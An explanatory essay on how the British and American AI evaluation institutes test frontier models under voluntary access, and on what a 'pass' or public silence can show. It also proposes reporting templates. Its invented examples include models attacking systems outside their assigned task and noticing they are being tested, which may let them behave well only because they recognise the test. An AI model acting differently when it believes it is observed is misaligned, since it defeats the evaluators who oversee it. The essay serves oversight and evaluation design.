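Neither institute claims to certify models as safe. Describing its early work, the AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function". It said its role was to check developers' claims, help them improve their safeguards and keep the government informed. NIST's May 2026 announcement about the American centre, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, doesn't offer certification either. It lists the aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of what AI can do. A developer who presents a test by either body as official approval is therefore claiming an endorsement that neither has offered.

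Evaluators that cannot block a release can still have deep access. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISSI models with reduced or no safeguards, staff from other agencies can join the tests, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISSI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These counts show the evaluators' experience, but not how many models had problems or how many problems the developers fixed.

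AISI is much larger than CAISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

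### How access and publication changed in 2026

In early May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five developers described as major American labs in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* were taking part. But the centre still had no permanent legal standing, and in April it had lost a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

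In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented an executive order on AI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, reports that officials also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Testing continued inside the government. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

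The executive order also produced the voluntary framework for testing hacking ability, which Stanciuc reported complete on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and would give the details only to selected companies. It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without seeing the framework, an outsider who learns that a model passed cannot know what it had to do, or fail to do, to pass.

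Britain's AISI had difficulty getting access to models. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain American organisations could have it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies released all three on 22 September. AISI had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still gave it access to a range of the most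 important models.

The American government reversed its request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

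As of early December, AISI has regained its access and is due to receive more money, but it has no new powers. CAISSI still tests models, but by November it had no permanent director and was not publishing its research. According to the Associated Press, the White House had also asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Future American policy partly depends on the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with 120 days to make recommendations. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that AI companies have signed voluntary commitments to independent audits.

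### What the public can learn from silence

When a government institute tests models and the public hears of no problem, people may take the silence as a pass. How much it is worth depends on three probabilities: that the institute gets to test a dangerous model (a), that its test detects the danger (d), and that the finding reaches the public (r). Each of the last two is conditional on the step before it. The chance of hearing nothing about a dangerous model is then:

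P(no public warning | dangerous) = 1 − a × d × r

If acceptable models never draw a warning, this is also the likelihood ratio of silence. The table uses invented figures. It assumes that the test detects 80 per cent of dangerous models and that, before any testing, the model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous.

| Chance of access (a) | Chance of publication (r) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of danger after silence |
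|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.2 | 17% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.6 | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.8 | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 50% |

The last row resembles CAISSI's situation since June, at least for its own reports. Its tests may be excellent, and officials who see the results can learn a great deal from them, but the public can't conclude anything about a model from CAISSI's silence.

Findings can still become public through a developer's system card. Transformer observes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found none, or the developers may have left out what it found, perhaps at its request. These two explanations imply very different things about how good its tests are.

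Evaluators are also probably more likely to get access to some models than others. Developers could withhold a model they expect to do badly, although the events of September show that access can fail for other reasons. The American government wanted to protect its own systems from models with strong hacking skills, so AISI was most likely to miss the models for which its hacking tests mattered most. A record of passes on other models is little evidence about how these models would do.

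Outsiders often can't tell whether a test took place. In January, a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind did to Gemini 3. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

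### Short tests and borrowed authority

An institute that cannot delay a release has to fit its work into the time the developer allows. Even the AI Security Institute's quickest tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the institute has low confidence that they show the most a model can do. If the model is released before slower tests can start, a pass is no more reliable than the quick tests.

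An evaluator that loses a few days can lose most of its evidence, because setup and checking take about as long for a small test as for a large one. Suppose an institute can complete 40 runs of an agent task per day, and needs two days to set up and three to read the logs. A ten-day window leaves time for 200 runs. If none fails, the institute can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 per cent. A six-day window leaves time for 40 runs, and if none fails, the institute can conclude only that the rate is below 7.2 per cent.

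Dependence on the developer may also affect how the institute words its findings, because staff who need access to the next model have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that owns it. AISI's published record is somewhat reassuring, since its October analysis of Mythos 5 was unflattering to Anthropic. However, that analysis came months after the model's release, too late to affect the launch.

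The phrase "tested by AISI" can therefore give a developer more credit than the test justifies, because it applies to a three-day test as well as a six-week one, whether or not the model passed. To prevent this, the institute could agree with the developer before testing that any public mention of the test must include a short statement, written by the institute, giving the dates, the access, the claim tested and the result. The agreement should also let the institute publish the statement itself after release, in case the developer never mentions the test.

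### The case for voluntary access

The main argument for the present arrangement is that it gets testers cooperation that is hard to compel. A developer can comply with a legal demand by handing over the finished model and a manual, but good tests also need a version without safeguards, help with the scaffold, and engineers who will explain odd results. Companies are more willing to provide these to an adviser than to an official who might use the results to stop a launch.

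Evidence suggests that this cooperation produces results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting specialists despite paying less than companies do. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that other governments are using it as a blueprint. A body without formal powers can also change its methods quickly, which matters because tests can go out of date within months.

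Even a law might not secure better access for Britain. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but companies could respond by launching there later or not at all. The American government could also forbid them to comply.

Finally, an evaluator with the power to block releases would need a standard for deciding when to use it. If the science cannot support certification, an agency that had to approve each model would either approve models on weak evidence or hold back many acceptable ones. Some of President Trump's advisers have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. The public might also trust an official approval more than the evidence justified.

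### The case against it

The arrangement has been easy to disrupt. One request from the White House put AISI's access in doubt for several weeks, and another ended CAISI's public reports. No law prevented either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise praise AISI, warn that its dependence on developers' goodwill threatens the way it works.

A bad result also has no guaranteed effect. Developers told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under voluntary testing, outside evaluators do some of the testing, but the company still decides whether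 its model has passed.

The US government showed in 2026 that it could block a model without a licensing law. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took it offline. Yet Transformer reports that the centre's evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle between advisers, ministers and business leaders. No rule connected the government's power to block a model to the test results. Without such a rule, a developer cannot know what result would let it release a model, and the public cannot check whether a decision followed the evidence.

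People who otherwise disagree about regulation share an objection to secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one, and argues that doing so undermines the scheme's credibility. Some details are kept secret for good reason, since a list of successful attacks would help attackers and publishing the questions would spoil the test. But publishing the number of trials, the number of failures and the claim tested would rarely do either.

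### What legal duties would change

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) proposes that AISI keep supplying technical evidence, ministers decide which risks are acceptable, and a separate new regulator enforce those decisions. The committee notes that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, incident reports, or action when the state and a company disagree about safety. Developers might still become more guarded with AISI if its findings could reach the regulator, but they could no longer refuse testing.

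The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a 2025 code of practice describes one way to comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, except where a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or where the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exception applies an earlier model's pass to a new model, which is hard to justify if the new model is more capable.

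In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

| Arrangement | Access for outside testers | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Britain now | Voluntary | None for AISI |
| United States now | Voluntary | None for CAISSI, though other officials have used export controls |
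| European Union | The European Commission can demand access | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Commons committee's proposal | Required by law | A new regulator could delay or prohibit deployment |
| Amodei's proposal | Required by law | The government could block risky training |

Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would leave time for red-teaming and other tests that take several weeks, but the wait would apply to a company's internal use of the model, not to its release.

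Legal duties mainly make it more likely that evaluators get access to a model and, if the law requires publication, that their results are published. They do not improve the test itself. In the invented example above, guaranteed access and full publication reduce the probability that a model is dangerous when the evaluator stays silent to 17 per cent. Reducing it further would require a test that detects more than 80 per cent of dangerous models.

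### What an advisory report should contain

An institute that cannot block a release can influence it only through what it tells the people who decide and the public. Its report therefore has to include enough information for readers to judge the pass without relying on the developer's summary.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which the evaluator completes once for each model and each kind of harm. The fields cover the threat model and elicitation method as well as the statistics. In one field, the evaluator states the strongest claim that the design can support. For example, if the failure rate that matters is 1 in 10,000, a run of 520 prompts with no failures supports only an upper bound on the failure rate. In another field, the evaluator states whether the harm may be too rare for any practical test to rule out and, if so, names the other evidence for safety.

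Kaur argues that developers already hold all the data the template needs. An outside institute is less likely to, and may need the developer to supply a positive control. The template also calls for the prior odds of danger and an estimate of how harmful a wrong release would be, which an institute has no special authority to set. The institute can instead publish the likelihood ratio and let decision-makers combine it with their own figures.

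STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, fills some gaps in Kaur's template. Twenty-three experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a specific threat, who wrote and graded the questions, how people performed on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. The human comparison is especially important for a pass, because a score of 40 per cent on virology questions could be reassuring if specialists score 90, but not if they score 35.

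In 2026 the institutes' network, NAAIMES, published a best-practice statement that covers how to run question-and-answer tests but not how to interpret the results. An institute can therefore cite it for how it ran such a test, but not for what it concludes from a pass. More guidance may follow. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

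The following table combines these recommendations with the main lessons from testing agents. The example is invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The exact behaviour or ability, and the harm it could lead to | Whether the model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task |
| Model and access | Version, safeguards, what testers could see, and dates | Version of 1 November, filters off, written reasoning visible, tested 3–12 November |
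| Trials and events | What counts as a trial, how many there were, and how many failed | 60 coding tasks, five runs of each, no attacks in 300 runs |
| Upper bound | The bound with and without an allowance for related trials | 1.0% if all runs are independent; 4.9% if the five runs of a task always end alike |
| Elicitation | Scaffold, tools, token budget, refusals and broken runs | The developer's scaffold, 20 million tokens per run, no refusals or tool failures |
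| Positive control | A model known to have the problem, and how often the test revealed it | An earlier model attacked outside systems in 24 of the 60 tasks |
| Evaluation awareness | How often the model mentioned a test, and how testers counted | Mentioned in 90 runs; no attacks in the other 210 |
| Not tested | Important conditions that the test left out | Live internet access, tasks longer than two hours, users who request an attack |
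| Expiry | Changes that require a new test, and a final date | Further training, new tools, or 1 May 2027 |

Expiry conditions matter more for an adviser than for a regulator, because an adviser cannot withdraw a licence when circumstances change. The AI Security Institute has listed developments that should prompt new tests, including major updates to the model, added tools such as web search, a service that lets customers train the model further, and new agent software or attack methods from outside the company. These outside developments can make a pass obsolete without any action by the developer, so the report should also give a fixed expiry date.

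The institute doesn't have to do all this work in the days before release. Kaur suggests that independent evaluators should also judge whether a developer's test design can support the developer's claims, including whether the design has enough trials and covers the right conditions. The institute could review the design while the model is still in training, then use its short period of access to repeat the most important tests.

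### Rewriting "no concerning behaviour was observed"

A report on the test in the table might state only that "no concerning behaviour was observed". That sentence would be equally true after 10 runs, when the upper bound would be 26 per cent, and after 10,000, when it would be 0.03 per cent. It also leaves out who looked and what they would have counted as concerning. If nobody defined the term before the test, the evaluators could have decided afterwards that a borderline action was acceptable.

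The data in the table support this claim instead:

> In 300 runs across 60 simulated coding tasks, the model never attacked a computer system outside its task. This result is compatible with attacks in up to 5 per cent of similar tasks. In 90 of the runs, the model mentioned that it was being tested. We did not test it with live internet access.

The claim uses the higher of the two bounds because repeated runs of one task may well have the same outcome. The control attacked outside systems in 40 per cent of the tasks, so a model with the same tendency would almost never complete all 60 without an attack by chance. But a model that attacks in only 1 task in 100 would do so 55 per cent of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence against a rarer problem, but good evidence that the new model attacks less often than the control, unless the new model behaved well because it recognised the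 test.

A developer may want a shorter version for its system card. One sentence can state both the result and its limit: "The institute found no attacks on outside systems in 300 simulated runs, which leaves a rate of up to 5 per cent possible." The institute should agree on such wording with the developer before it knows the outcome. Once a launch is days away, the developer has more reason to resist including the limit, and an institute that needs access to the next model is under more pressure to leave it out.
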